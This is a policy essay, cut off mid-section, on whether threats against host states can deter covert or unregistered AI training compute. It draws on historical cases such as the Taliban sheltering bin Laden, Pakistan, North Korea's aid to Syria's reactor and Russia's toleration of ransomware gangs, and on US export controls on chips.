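# Deterring States That Host Covert or Unregistered AI Computing

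## The problem and the main ideas

Some researchers and politicians want international limits on the largest AI training runs. A developer can evade such limits by moving its computers to a country that does not apply them. Other governments could deter that country, the host state, by announcing in advance that they will hold it responsible for the computing it shelters.

A company that wants to train a larger model than its own government permits could do so in another country. It could set up a subsidiary there, lease a warehouse with a good power connection and fill it with ten thousand AI chips, or rent the same number from a local operator. If the host government collects its taxes and asks no questions, the company could have the forbidden model within a few months without anyone in the host country breaking a local law. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier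 AI*, a brief by independent scientists, names renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions as a way for developers to get round checks that depend on the location of chips or on shipping records.

### What the company needs

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Analysts usually measure other chips against Nvidia's H100 and count them in "H100-equivalents". A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained model into a useful one. The chips process a vast body of data and, at each step, adjust the numbers inside the model to bring its output a little closer to the target. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, the network that links them, and their power supply and cooling.

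One AI chip, or even a hundred, is too few for a large training run. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations (FLOP) would take one chip about 800 years and ten thousand chips about a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task. It suggests limiting training runs to a tenth of that size, or 10^24 FLOP.

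They price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would cost a little over $300 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the company in the example needs about 13 megawatts, as much as a small town. Developers like to keep the chips in one place on a fast network because the chips constantly exchange results during training. This may be changing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters, and a company that can train this way can also place its clusters in several countries.

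People who design limits on AI tend to focus on computing because data and algorithms are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical and countable, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Chips also have to be kept somewhere, so limiting their use involves the state that hosts them.

### Four ways to be a host

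A data center looks much the same from outside whoever is responsible for it, but the host government's role can vary a great deal.

The host state may be running the project itself. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for undeclared facilities that states might deploy to evade an agreement, and examines whether states could place them under the sea. When the host is also the developer, a threat against the host is ordinary deterrence.

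A private company may run the site while the government knowingly lets it stay. The government might want the tax revenue or access to the finished model, or a minister might have a stake in the building. This is shelter in the proper sense, and it is what most people mean by a haven.

Alternatively, the government may not have noticed the site. A warehouse that draws 13 megawatts is easy to notice on a small national grid but much harder to notice in a large industrial region. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that detection gets much harder once sites are small. The government in the opening example falls somewhere between not knowing about the site and sheltering it, because it took care not to ask. An outside observer would struggle to tell whether it avoided asking or lacked the staff to ask.

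Another kind of capacity is lawful and foreign-owned, and nobody has to declare it. Selling computing across borders is an ordinary export business. Lokshin (2026) models this trade for 85 countries in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because hardware accounts for most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Buyers therefore care more about stable regulation, enforceable contracts and trust than about cheap power, and several countries that could produce computing cheaply do not become competitive exporters. One can infer that a country without the institutions respectable customers want might be tempted to attract other customers by not asking what they run.

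Outsiders could easily mistake ordinary computing capacity for hidden capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. So for most of the chips, outsiders can identify the owner but not the building. Concealment may explain very little of this gap, because Epoch concentrated on sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and no general rule requires the owners of the rest to publish an address.

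A developer's home government can also change what is lawful. In November 2026 President Trump announced that he would bar American companies from building AI data centres abroad and that any that did so could face an enormous tax, according to 444.hu's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the BBC. He gave few details, companies such as Meta and Google already have agreements to build overseas, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the ban. His stated aim was to keep the industry in the United States and out of China's reach, which has little to do with limits on training. Still, such a ban would make it unlawful at home for a company to build abroad, without placing any new duty on the host state.

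### Threatening the landlord

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, and deterrence by denial does so by making the act unlikely to succeed. Against the company in the example, punishment would mean prosecuting its directors, and denial would mean preventing it from getting ten thousand chips.

A threat against the host uses punishment to bring about denial. A foreign government threatens to punish the host state unless it sends inspectors, cuts the power or evicts the tenant. This approach is attractive because the host has police, courts and some control over the electricity supply, all of which the foreign government lacks there. The host state also cannot relocate to escape punishment, whereas the company may by then have moved its money and staff out of reach of its home courts.

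The weakness comes from the same arrangement. In ordinary deterrence, the party being threatened decides whether to carry out the act and knows whether it did. Here there are three parties: the state making the threat, the host and the developer. The host is the one threatened, but it may have no control over the activity. Its government may not have found the site, may be too weak to evict a tenant with powerful friends, or may have signed a contract that its own courts will enforce. The developer suffers only if the host gives way, and if it was renting its chips, it can rent again in another country. Earlier threats against states that sheltered terrorists had the same three-party structure.

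All this makes assurance matter more than usual. Assurance is a credible promise that the target will not be punished if it complies. Let C be the harm the penalty would do to the host, p the chance that the host suffers it after sheltering a site, and q the chance that the host suffers it despite having done everything it reasonably could. The threat then gives the host an incentive to comply of (p − q) × C. For the threat to work, this has to exceed the income the host would lose from the site plus the expense of finding and closing such sites.

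In an invented example with a penalty of $10 billion, p at 60 per cent and q at 10 per cent, acting reduces the host's expected penalty by $5 billion. If q rises to 50 per cent, the reduction falls to $1 billion, and doubling the penalty raises it to only $2 billion. Real governments do not calculate like this, and some care more about not being seen to yield than about any sum. Still, a government that expects to be blamed whether or not it acts has little reason to pay for inspectors, and the government most likely to expect this is one that has already failed to notice a site.

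A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly, in advance, about how it will respond to a given step. This can differ from what the government privately plans and from what it eventually does. The government has to announce a penalty before a state decides to host the computing, because a penalty announced after the chips are running can deter only future hosts.

### The rule that is missing

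A threat to punish a state for hosting unregistered computing requires a register. News searches up to late November 2026 found no international register of AI computing capacity in force.

There are many proposals for overseeing AI computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider would verify the notification before giving the developer access. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs. Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing that a coalition of states locate existing chips, track new ones and keep large concentrations of chips in monitored facilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds a treaty based on a computing threshold. None of these schemes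 is binding, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

Diplomatic statements in autumn 2026 called for more oversight of AI but did not address states that host covert computing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, 22 leaders asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Britain and France did sign Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, together with seven other governments and nine companies. It provides for a shared public repository of findings from tests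 of AI models, but not of information on who has how many chips and where. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a law professor who expects little from the declaration because it is voluntary.

A week later, the United States joined nine other countries in the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The agreement is closer to guarding one's own data centres than to disclosing them. Even the Antalya pledge on AI's electricity and water use, prepared for the COP31 climate conference, relies on voluntary commitments. Libnanews' *IA* notes that participants can choose whether theirs are published.

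An understanding between the United States and China would matter more than any of these. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the agenda is to avoid misunderstandings, share testing practices, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in China in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and quoted Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

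The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions self-reporting requirements in the EU, the United States and China, under which developers report on their AI systems' capacities. Such rules bind companies within one jurisdiction and put no obligation on a foreign host. The government in the opening example has therefore broken no international promise, unless the chips reached it in breach of another country's export controls. Anyone who wants to threaten it must first either get a rule agreed or announce one unilaterally. If the rule is unilateral, the host can reply that it is running a lawful business of a kind its accusers also run.

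### Why states outside an agreement matter so much

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would likely hold for a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. They conclude that a halt has to extend to all countries.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced that draft treaty, has also described how countries outside an agreement could undo it without building a dangerous model themselves. Members could secretly move research into unmonitored countries, and the suspicion that they were doing so would erode trust among the rest. Few people are able to advance the most capable systems, so even a few specialists who emigrated could make a large difference to a foreign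 project. Members would have to monitor every state outside the agreement, and the expense would fall hardest on small members. Companies inside would lobby against rules that their competitors outside escape. Research outside could also gradually reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run. These arguments come from people who want a halt, and there is no existing treaty to test them on, though the lobbying argument, at least, doesn't depend on unusual assumptions about AI.

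The threat from any one haven is easy to overstate at present. Ten thousand H100s are about 0.05 per cent of the chips in Epoch's count, and a company using them in a haven would not overtake rivals who were free to use the rest. The company would matter once a limit on training had stopped those rivals. Such a limit therefore makes havens more valuable to companies that want to evade it, and increasingly so as others comply better.

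The MIRI team nevertheless maintains that an agreement can work without universal membership. This is mostly consistent with the draft treaty, because the limits would have to reach every country but not every country would have to sign. The team relies chiefly on denying chips to states outside the agreement. If the members controlled the supply of chips and the machines that make them, an outside state could not buy enough for a large run, and the chips it already had would wear out and become obsolete. Members would back this up with sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or seizure, and would offer access to their own computing as an inducement to join. The scheme depends on both the United States and China joining, which seems a distant prospect after November 2026. Chips already abroad would also keep working for years, and during that time the host government's willingness to act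 would matter a good deal.

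## What threats against states that shelter terrorists or pass on weapons have achieved

Governments have often threatened other states over the people they shelter or the weapons they pass on. This history is the best available evidence on whether threats can make a state act against the people it shelters. The United States made most of the threats discussed here. Most of the famous ones failed, but famous threats are a poor sample of all threats.

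### The Taliban and bin Laden

By 1998 the Taliban, an Islamist movement, ruled most of Afghanistan and were hosting Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. On 7 August that year al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and two weeks later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004), the United States also formally warned the Taliban that as long as they sheltered bin Laden's network, it would hold them directly responsible for any attack the network made on Americans anywhere.

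For three years, American diplomats warned the Taliban that they would be held responsible for attacks by terrorists they sheltered. *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2004) counts 33 attempts before September 2001 to get the Taliban to expel bin Laden. The wording of the warnings hardly changed. In October 1998 the State Department said it would "hold the Taliban directly responsible for any terrorist activities bin Ladin engages in". In June 2001 it was still warning them that they would answer for deaths caused by terrorists trained in Afghanistan, according to a document quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

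It is hard to establish what the Taliban gained by sheltering Osama bin Laden, because they gave different explanations at different times. They told American diplomats that tribal custom obliged them to protect a guest and that Afghans would overthrow them if they handed him over. Their envoy to the United Nations said that very few Afghans wanted bin Laden there and that 80 per cent of Taliban officials opposed sheltering him. The decision belonged to Mullah Omar, the supreme leader. The 9/11 Commission describes the bond between the two sides as deep and personal, and reports that Omar had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his support for bin Laden. Al-Qaeda also supplied money and fighters for the Taliban's civil war against the Northern Alliance.

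The missile strikes had a brief effect. Two days later Omar telephoned the State Department, in his only known direct contact with American officials, and Taliban delegates in Islamabad asked what would happen to bin Laden if he went to Saudi Arabia. By September, though, Omar had told a Saudi envoy that he would not expel bin Laden, and two Taliban clerics had ruled that Muslims must protect him. By October American diplomats were calling the strikes "a wasting asset". The Taliban also asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. Washington sent evidence, which the Taliban's Supreme Court ruled insufficient in November. An aide to Omar told the Americans that the court had never received their video evidence because it contained "nothing new".

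President Clinton then imposed economic sanctions on the Taliban in July 1999. In October the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban surrender bin Laden and imposed economic and travel sanctions, and it added an arms embargo in December 2000. For a few weeks in late 1999 Omar hinted that bin Laden might leave, and some American officials thought the Taliban wanted a way to save face. But the Commission found that none of the pressure had any visible effect on Omar. He cared little about foreign trade, and he had almost no diplomatic contact with the West because he refused to meet non-Muslims. Pakistan continued its military aid to the Taliban despite the embargo.

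The United States did not carry out its threat. On 12 October 2000 al-Qaeda suicide bombers blew a hole in the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. The warning, as worded, made the Taliban answerable for the attack, yet neither Clinton nor his successor, George W. Bush, struck Afghanistan in the next eleven months. To the Taliban, p, the chance that the host suffers for sheltering its guest, must have looked low, and the penalties actually imposed did little harm to anything Omar valued. The United States had taken more care to assure the Taliban that they would be spared if they complied. In September 2000 its ambassador to Pakistan told a Taliban official that the United States "was not out to destroy the Taliban" and could have a different relationship with them once they had settled the matter of bin Laden.

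After the attacks of 11 September 2001, punishment was clearly likely. That evening Bush promised to make "no distinction" between the terrorists and those who harboured them (9/11 Commission, 2004). In a speech to Congress on 20 September, he demanded that the Taliban hand over every al-Qaeda leader in Afghanistan and close every training camp. He also extended the threat to any nation that continued to harbour or support terrorists, saying the United States would regard it "as a hostile regime" (quoted in Tufts University, *Paper 1 Annotated Bibliography*, 2023).

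The head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, Mahmud Ahmed, took the American demands to Omar and reported that he was frightened. Declassified cables in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011) show that by the end of September Omar had agreed only to "think about" proposals. On 7 October Washington told him in a private message that it held Taliban leaders "personally responsible" for terrorism against American interests and that "every pillar of the Taliban regime will be destroyed", the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reports. The bombing began the same day.

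By then p was close to 1, but q, the chance that the Taliban would suffer even if they complied, had risen too. The American ambassador had told Pakistan's president that the time for dialogue with the Taliban was over, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was recommending a new regime in Afghanistan as a goal of the war. That left Omar little reason to give up bin Laden. Compliance might still have helped, since Bush's first idea was to strike, pause and see whether the Taliban had got the message, but Omar never complied.

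Some of his colleagues had taken the threat seriously, including Wakil Ahmad Muttawakil, the Taliban's foreign minister, who did not make the decision. Muttawakil later said he had warned the Americans of a coming attack because he feared they would respond with a war on Afghanistan.

The United States carried out its threat against the Taliban in full, but three years late. The Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001 and regained it in August 2021. Less than a year later, an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, at a house in central Kabul. Even the destruction of the first Taliban regime had not persuaded the second to stop sheltering al-Qaeda.

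### Pakistan's partial compliance

Pakistan was the Taliban's main patron. It hoped to gain a friendly force in Kabul, leverage against India and perhaps a gas pipeline from Central Asia, according to *The Taliban File* (Gandhi, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. In the 1990s Washington had avoided threatening Pakistan seriously. Two days before the embassy bombings, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright refused to list it as a state sponsor of terrorism because she thought this would end American influence there. Her deputy, Strobe Talbott, believed the only penalties left were sanctions that would bankrupt the country and might bring "total chaos" to a state with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's generals were well placed to know that penalties this severe might never be used.

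On 12 September 2001 Richard Armitage, the US Deputy Secretary of State, told Pakistan's intelligence chief, Mahmud Ahmed, who was visiting Washington, that Pakistan faced "a black-and-white choice, with no grey". The next day Armitage gave him seven demands. Pakistan had to stop al-Qaeda at its border, open its airspace and bases, share intelligence, condemn the attacks publicly, and cut off fuel and recruits for the Taliban. If the Taliban continued to shelter bin Laden, Pakistan also had to break relations with them and end its support. Bush's advisers had concluded that Pakistan would be at risk if it refused. President Pervez Musharraf later claimed that Armitage had threatened to bomb the country back to the Stone Age, which Armitage denied.

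Musharraf accepted all seven demands within about a day. Over the next two years his security services helped capture several of al-Qaeda's most senior planners. The threat worked about as quickly as any against a host state has, but American rewards also helped. The embassy in Islamabad reported that Musharraf expected a political backlash at home and needed to show that Pakistan was benefiting. Washington lifted sanctions within days and gave Pakistan more than $30 billion in aid and military reimbursements over the next fifteen years.

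Pakistan was slow to act on the seventh demand, which concerned its diplomatic relations with the Taliban. Two weeks later, Armitage acknowledged in the U.S. Department of State's *Interview of Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage* (2001) that Pakistan still had these relations, whereas Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had cut theirs. Pakistan did not break off relations until November, after Kabul had fallen. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote in a memorandum to Bush, which the National Security Archive has published, that Musharraf was pressing for a future Afghan government that would support Pakistan's interests.

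The Taliban's leaders crossed into Pakistan and regrouped. Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador in Kabul, quoted in Deccan Herald, traced their resurgence in 2005 to four years in "a sanctuary beyond the reach of either government". The National Security Archive concludes that Pakistan helped against al-Qaeda while serving as a haven for the Taliban, the middle course that Armitage had ruled out. In 2011 American commandos found bin Laden in Abbottabad, near Pakistan's military academy, though no public evidence shows that Pakistan's leaders knew he was there.

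Pakistan tended to comply where the United States could verify compliance and where complying meant giving up little. Landing rights and the arrest of a wanted man were easy to check. It was much harder to check whether Pakistan's intelligence service had stopped supporting the Taliban, an ally Pakistan had spent years acquiring. The United States had also come to depend on Pakistani roads and ports to supply its army in Afghanistan, so it could not easily punish Pakistan for the demands it had not met. A state hosting covert compute could likewise close the one data centre that foreign governments had identified and keep its others running.

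### Which governments give way

In two less famous cases, the host did give way. In 1996 Sudan, under UN sanctions and pressure from several governments, made bin Laden leave, and he went to Afghanistan. When American diplomats raised the subject with a Taliban official a year later, the official replied that Saudi Arabia had expelled bin Laden to Sudan and Sudan had expelled him to Afghanistan, and asked where they wanted him to go next. Expelling him solved Sudan's problem but left the United States with a worse one. A developer using rented chips could move more easily than bin Laden did.

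In October 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with war and moved troops towards the border. Syria had sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish militant group PKK, for most of two decades. Öcalan left within days, and Syria signed an agreement that month to stop supporting the PKK. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later. Turkey was a neighbour with a much stronger army, its demand was specific, and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, had firm control of his security services.

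Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman argue that Assad's control over Syria was the deciding factor. *Triadic Deterrence* (2012) examines how Israel tried, from 1949 onwards, to make neighbouring states stop armed groups from attacking it across their borders. It finds that strong regimes yield more readily than weak ones, even though weak ones have less with which to resist. A strong regime, in the paper's sense, has institutions that carry out its orders and a secure hold on its society, so it can rein in a militant group and survive the anger this causes. A weak regime may be unable to rein in the group and afraid of the anger it would cause by trying, and punishment from outside can weaken it further.

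They base this on comparing the same hosts at different times. Gamal Abdel Nasser had only recently taken power in Egypt when Israel raided Gaza in February 1955 and killed nearly forty Egyptian soldiers. He then began to sponsor the kind of cross-border raids that Egypt had earlier tried to restrain. Once his rule was secure, the border stayed fairly quiet for a decade. In Syria, the unstable governments of the 1960s backed Palestinian raids despite heavy Israeli reprisals. Assad, who took power in 1970, kept the Golan front quiet from 1974.

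Other factors could explain some of this. United Nations troops were stationed on the Egyptian border during the quiet decade, and Assad continued to support armed groups that fought Israel from Lebanon, so Israel's retaliation fell on Lebanon rather than Syria. The sample is also small, with only four hosts and one threatening state even after *Triadic Coercion* (2018), a later book by Pearlman and Atzili, adds Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority. But comparing each host over time is a good way to study this question, because the regime's strength changes while the country, its neighbour and their quarrel stay the same.

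A government with firm control of its territory could probably close a covert data centre under pressure, but it could also run one for itself. Havens that arise through neglect or bribery are most likely to appear where government control is weak, which is also where threats work worst. Governments can also claim weakness as an excuse. The Taliban said they would fall if they surrendered bin Laden, and US officials could not tell how far this was true.

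Statistical work gives a slightly more hopeful picture. David Carter's *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012) uses data on terrorist groups and their state sponsors to examine whether groups fell apart from within or were destroyed by force by the state they were attacking. Money, weapons and training from a sponsor helped a group hold together, but a safe haven raised the risk that the group's enemy would destroy it. Carter argues that a host facing military action has a reason to give the threatening state information about the group, and can do so while publicly refusing to expel it.

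The data cannot directly show that hosts secretly betray the groups they shelter, and a group with a fixed base is easier to find and bomb even without a betrayal. If Carter is right, though, some threats that seem to fail work in secret. A government that would never admit to hosting a hidden data centre might still tell a foreign intelligence service where it is.

### North Korea's reactor in Syria

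Weapons transfers ought to be easier to deter than sanctuary, because the threatened state normally controls the weapons. On 9 October 2006, after North Korea announced its first nuclear test, Bush warned that if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to states or non-state groups, "we would hold North Korea fully accountable of the consequences of such action" (White House, *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, 2006). Two days later he repeated that the United States had no intention of attacking the country, according to RFE/RL's *Bush Warns Of 'Serious Repercussions' For Pyongyang* (2006).

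North Korea was then helping Syria build a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates. American intelligence officials later said that the two countries had begun construction in about 2001 and that the design resembled North Korea's own plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea most likely did it for money. Work continued after the warning. Israel obtained photographs of the reactor's interior, shared them with Washington in the spring of 2007 and asked the United States to bomb the site. Bush declined, partly because the CIA had found no plant for turning the reactor's fuel into weapons. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

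The bombing hit Syria, the recipient, while North Korea, the supplier that Bush had threatened, went on negotiating with the United States. North Korea had agreed in February 2007 to shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel oil. In October, a month after the bombing, it promised to disable the plant and repeated its pledge not to transfer nuclear materials, technology or know-how. Washington kept quiet about Syria until April 2008. Bush eased trade restrictions on North Korea that June and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in October.

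One can defend the decision not to punish North Korea. The talks offered a chance to stop it making more plutonium, which arguably mattered more than punishing it for a reactor that no longer existed. The threat also covered "nuclear weapons or material", and a reactor building is neither, at least until the fuel arrives. The United States had threatened to hold North Korea accountable for the consequences, and there were none because Israel destroyed the reactor. The deal with Syria was also several years old by 2006, so the warning could at most have stopped work already under way.

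Other governments could nevertheless see that the United States had caught North Korea doing something very close to what Washington had forbidden, then rewarded it for cooperating on something else. Washington made the same choice with Pakistan. A government that threatens a host usually wants several things from it, and must weigh enforcing the threat against the rest. If the host of a covert data centre also sells minerals, buys aircraft or provides a naval base, it may reasonably doubt that the government threatening it will put stopping the computing ahead of those interests.

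### Extending the threat to everyone

The Bush administration broadened its declaration while overlooking the breach. On 8 February 2008, two and a half months before the administration told the public about the Syrian reactor, the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to every country in a speech at Stanford University. He repeated it almost word for word on 28 May to representatives of some 80 governments. According to Boese's *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices*, the United States would hold any state, group or individual "fully accountable" for helping terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, including by providing money, expertise or "safe haven".

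Hadley's declaration was broader than the 2006 warning to North Korea in most respects. It applied to everyone, it covered many kinds of help, and a terrorist's attempt to acquire a weapon was enough to trigger it. But it covered only help to terrorists, whereas the 2006 warning had covered transfers to states. It therefore did not cover the one transfer that Washington knew had happened since the 2006 warning.

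Officials would not say what "fully accountable" meant. The State Department told Boese that a response might include diplomacy, seizing funds, military action or overwhelming force. Jean du Preez, a former South African arms control negotiator, asked what the United States would do if the plotters turned out to be an al-Qaeda cell in Italy or South Africa. A threat against every state includes friendly and powerful ones, such as Italy, against which the government would never carry it out, and doubt about those cases can spread to the others.

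Later officials kept the policy but sometimes changed the wording. In *Tackling the Terrorist Threat*, Wainstein (2009), Bush's outgoing homeland security adviser, repeated Hadley's formula and said the government should keep reinforcing it. The Obama administration put nearly the same sentence into its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. The White House's *National Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Terrorism* (2018) dropped the phrase "fully accountable". It warned would-be helpers that the United States would identify them and that the costs "will far outweigh any perceived benefits", and it tied this promise to better forensic methods for tracing nuclear, chemical and biological material to its source.

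No state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Litwak (2016) argued that the United States should keep its general threat ambiguous but tell North Korea explicitly that a deliberate transfer could bring a non-nuclear response aimed at removing the regime. He also noted that punishment can conflict with denial, because too much stress on punishment gives a state less reason to cooperate on securing its nuclear material.

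The declarations may have had little to do with the absence of known nuclear transfers to terrorists. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that a state would gain from such a transfer only if it could stay anonymous, and that it almost certainly could not. In the decade of terrorist incidents they examined, investigators identified the group responsible for 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or an allied country.

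They infer the sponsor from the group because there are few suspects. Few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would expect retaliation whether or not the United States had announced it.

The 97 per cent attribution rate is for massacres, after which governments spare no effort to find those responsible and the attackers often want the credit. Syria's reactor, which went undetected for about six years, is a better guide to activity that has not yet killed anyone, such as a covert training run. Investigators of a training run would also have many more countries to suspect, because any country with spare electricity can house a few thousand chips.

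### Russia and the ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the gangs that use it operate from Russia, where the authorities have mostly left them alone as long as they spare Russian targets. Of the cases here, this one looks most like a computing haven, because private operators make money using computers and a capable government chooses not to investigate. The arrangement has few drawbacks for Russia, and it brings in foreign money and harms rival countries. The US Treasury said in April 2021 that Russia's security service, the FSB, cultivated and co-opted criminal hackers.

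In May 2021 the gang DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden said he did not believe the Russian government was behind the attack, but that it had some responsibility to deal with it. In June, at a summit in Geneva, he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure he considered off limits. Two weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through the software supplier Kaseya. On 9 July Biden called Putin and said the United States expected Russia to act against ransomware from its territory, even when the state had not sponsored it, if Washington supplied enough information. When a reporter asked whether there would be consequences, Biden said yes but did not describe them.

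Little happened for months. REvil's websites disappeared in July and came back in September, when the deputy director of the FBI said he had seen no indication that Russia was cracking down. Meanwhile, the United States acted against the parts of the ransomware business it could reach, imposing sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange that handled ransoms, joining other countries in breaking into REvil's servers, and charging a suspect whom Poland had arrested. On 14 January 2022, the FSB raided 25 addresses, detained 14 alleged members of REvil, and announced that it had acted at the request of the United States. American officials believed that one of the men was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

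Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation ended. A Russian court eventually sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison for handling stolen payment data and malicious software. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 40 per cent in 2022 and passed $1 billion in 2023. Neither change is strong evidence about the threat's effect, because the war disrupted the gangs and more victims were refusing to pay.

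Biden's pressure may have produced the raid. Russia acted against people whom the Americans had named, and it explained why. But Russian troops were then massing on Ukraine's border, and the arrests may have been a gesture that required little of Russia, or a reminder of what Washington stood to lose by opposing Moscow. If Russia meant the arrests as an inducement, the raid shows that it could have acted at any time. Whatever the motive, Russia's help lasted only as long as the wider relationship did. Biden also had the strong advantage that every ransomware victim receives a note announcing the crime, and a threat over covert compute would lack that advantage.

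### Deterred hosts leave no record

These cases overrepresent failed threats because successes are harder to observe. A bombing, a reactor or a ransom note reveals a failure, but when a threat leads a minister to turn down a proposal, nobody outside the room hears about it. Adding more known cases does not correct this bias.

A little arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that N governments feel tempted to shelter something, that a threat deters a share d of them, and that outsiders discover a share s of the cases that go ahead. The number of failures the public sees is then N × (1 − d) × s. Three invented worlds give the same result:

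| Governments tempted (N) | Share deterred (d) | Share of remaining cases discovered (s) | Failures the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 75% | 15 |
| 20 | 0% | 75% | 15 |
| 150 | 0% | 10% | 15 |

The threat is a great success in the first world and does nothing in the other two, and in the third most of the sheltering also continues. Someone who knew only that there had been 15 scandals could not tell which world this was. It would be just as hard to interpret a record with no public failures, because the threat may have deterred everyone, nobody may have been tempted, or nobody may have been looking. For nuclear terrorism, Lieber and Press in effect argue that nobody was tempted, while officials who credit the "fully accountable" declarations prefer the explanation that the threat worked.

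The way governments choose whom to threaten also distorts the record. Diplomats usually ask politely first, and many hosts comply. Those that receive a public ultimatum have already refused, sometimes for years, as Omar had. Ultimatums therefore have a low success rate partly because of who receives them. A threat announced early, before any state had begun to host, would not necessarily fail as often.

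Researchers can partly get round this by comparing one host under different regimes, as Atzili and Pearlman did, or by counting an outcome that becomes visible whether or not the host admits to helping, as Carter did. Archives sometimes reveal a decision that a threat prevented, usually decades later. For covert compute, the missing number is s. Inspectors could estimate it by checking a random sample of large industrial sites, including ones that nobody suspects, and counting the undeclared data centres that intelligence services had missed. Until someone does this, a year without scandals will be compatible with every row of the table.

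## What pressure on countries hosting restricted AI chips has achieved

The United States restricts who may receive the most advanced AI chips and has pressed South-East Asian governments to help enforce those restrictions. No other existing policy comes as close to threatening a state over the computing on its territory. So far, host governments have acted mainly against smuggling, which earns them little. They have done much less about the more lucrative business of renting chips to Chinese companies, which the United States itself allowed until November 2026.

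Export controls are only loosely comparable to a limit on training. They govern where chips go and who may use them, but leave an American company free to train a model of any size, at home or in Malaysia. They also serve the United States' rivalry with China, which is the hosts' other large trading partner and would prefer that the hosts not help. But the hosts want more American-designed chips, which gives Washington leverage that a country threatening a haven would not always have.

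### Smuggling chips and renting them

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that wants more than it can lawfully buy can have an intermediary order chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia and then ship them on to China. This is called diversion, and it breaks American law. The company can also rent chips that stay in Malaysia and use them over the internet, as other businesses do with cloud computing.

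Renting computing capacity was generally legal until 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that selling such capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice.

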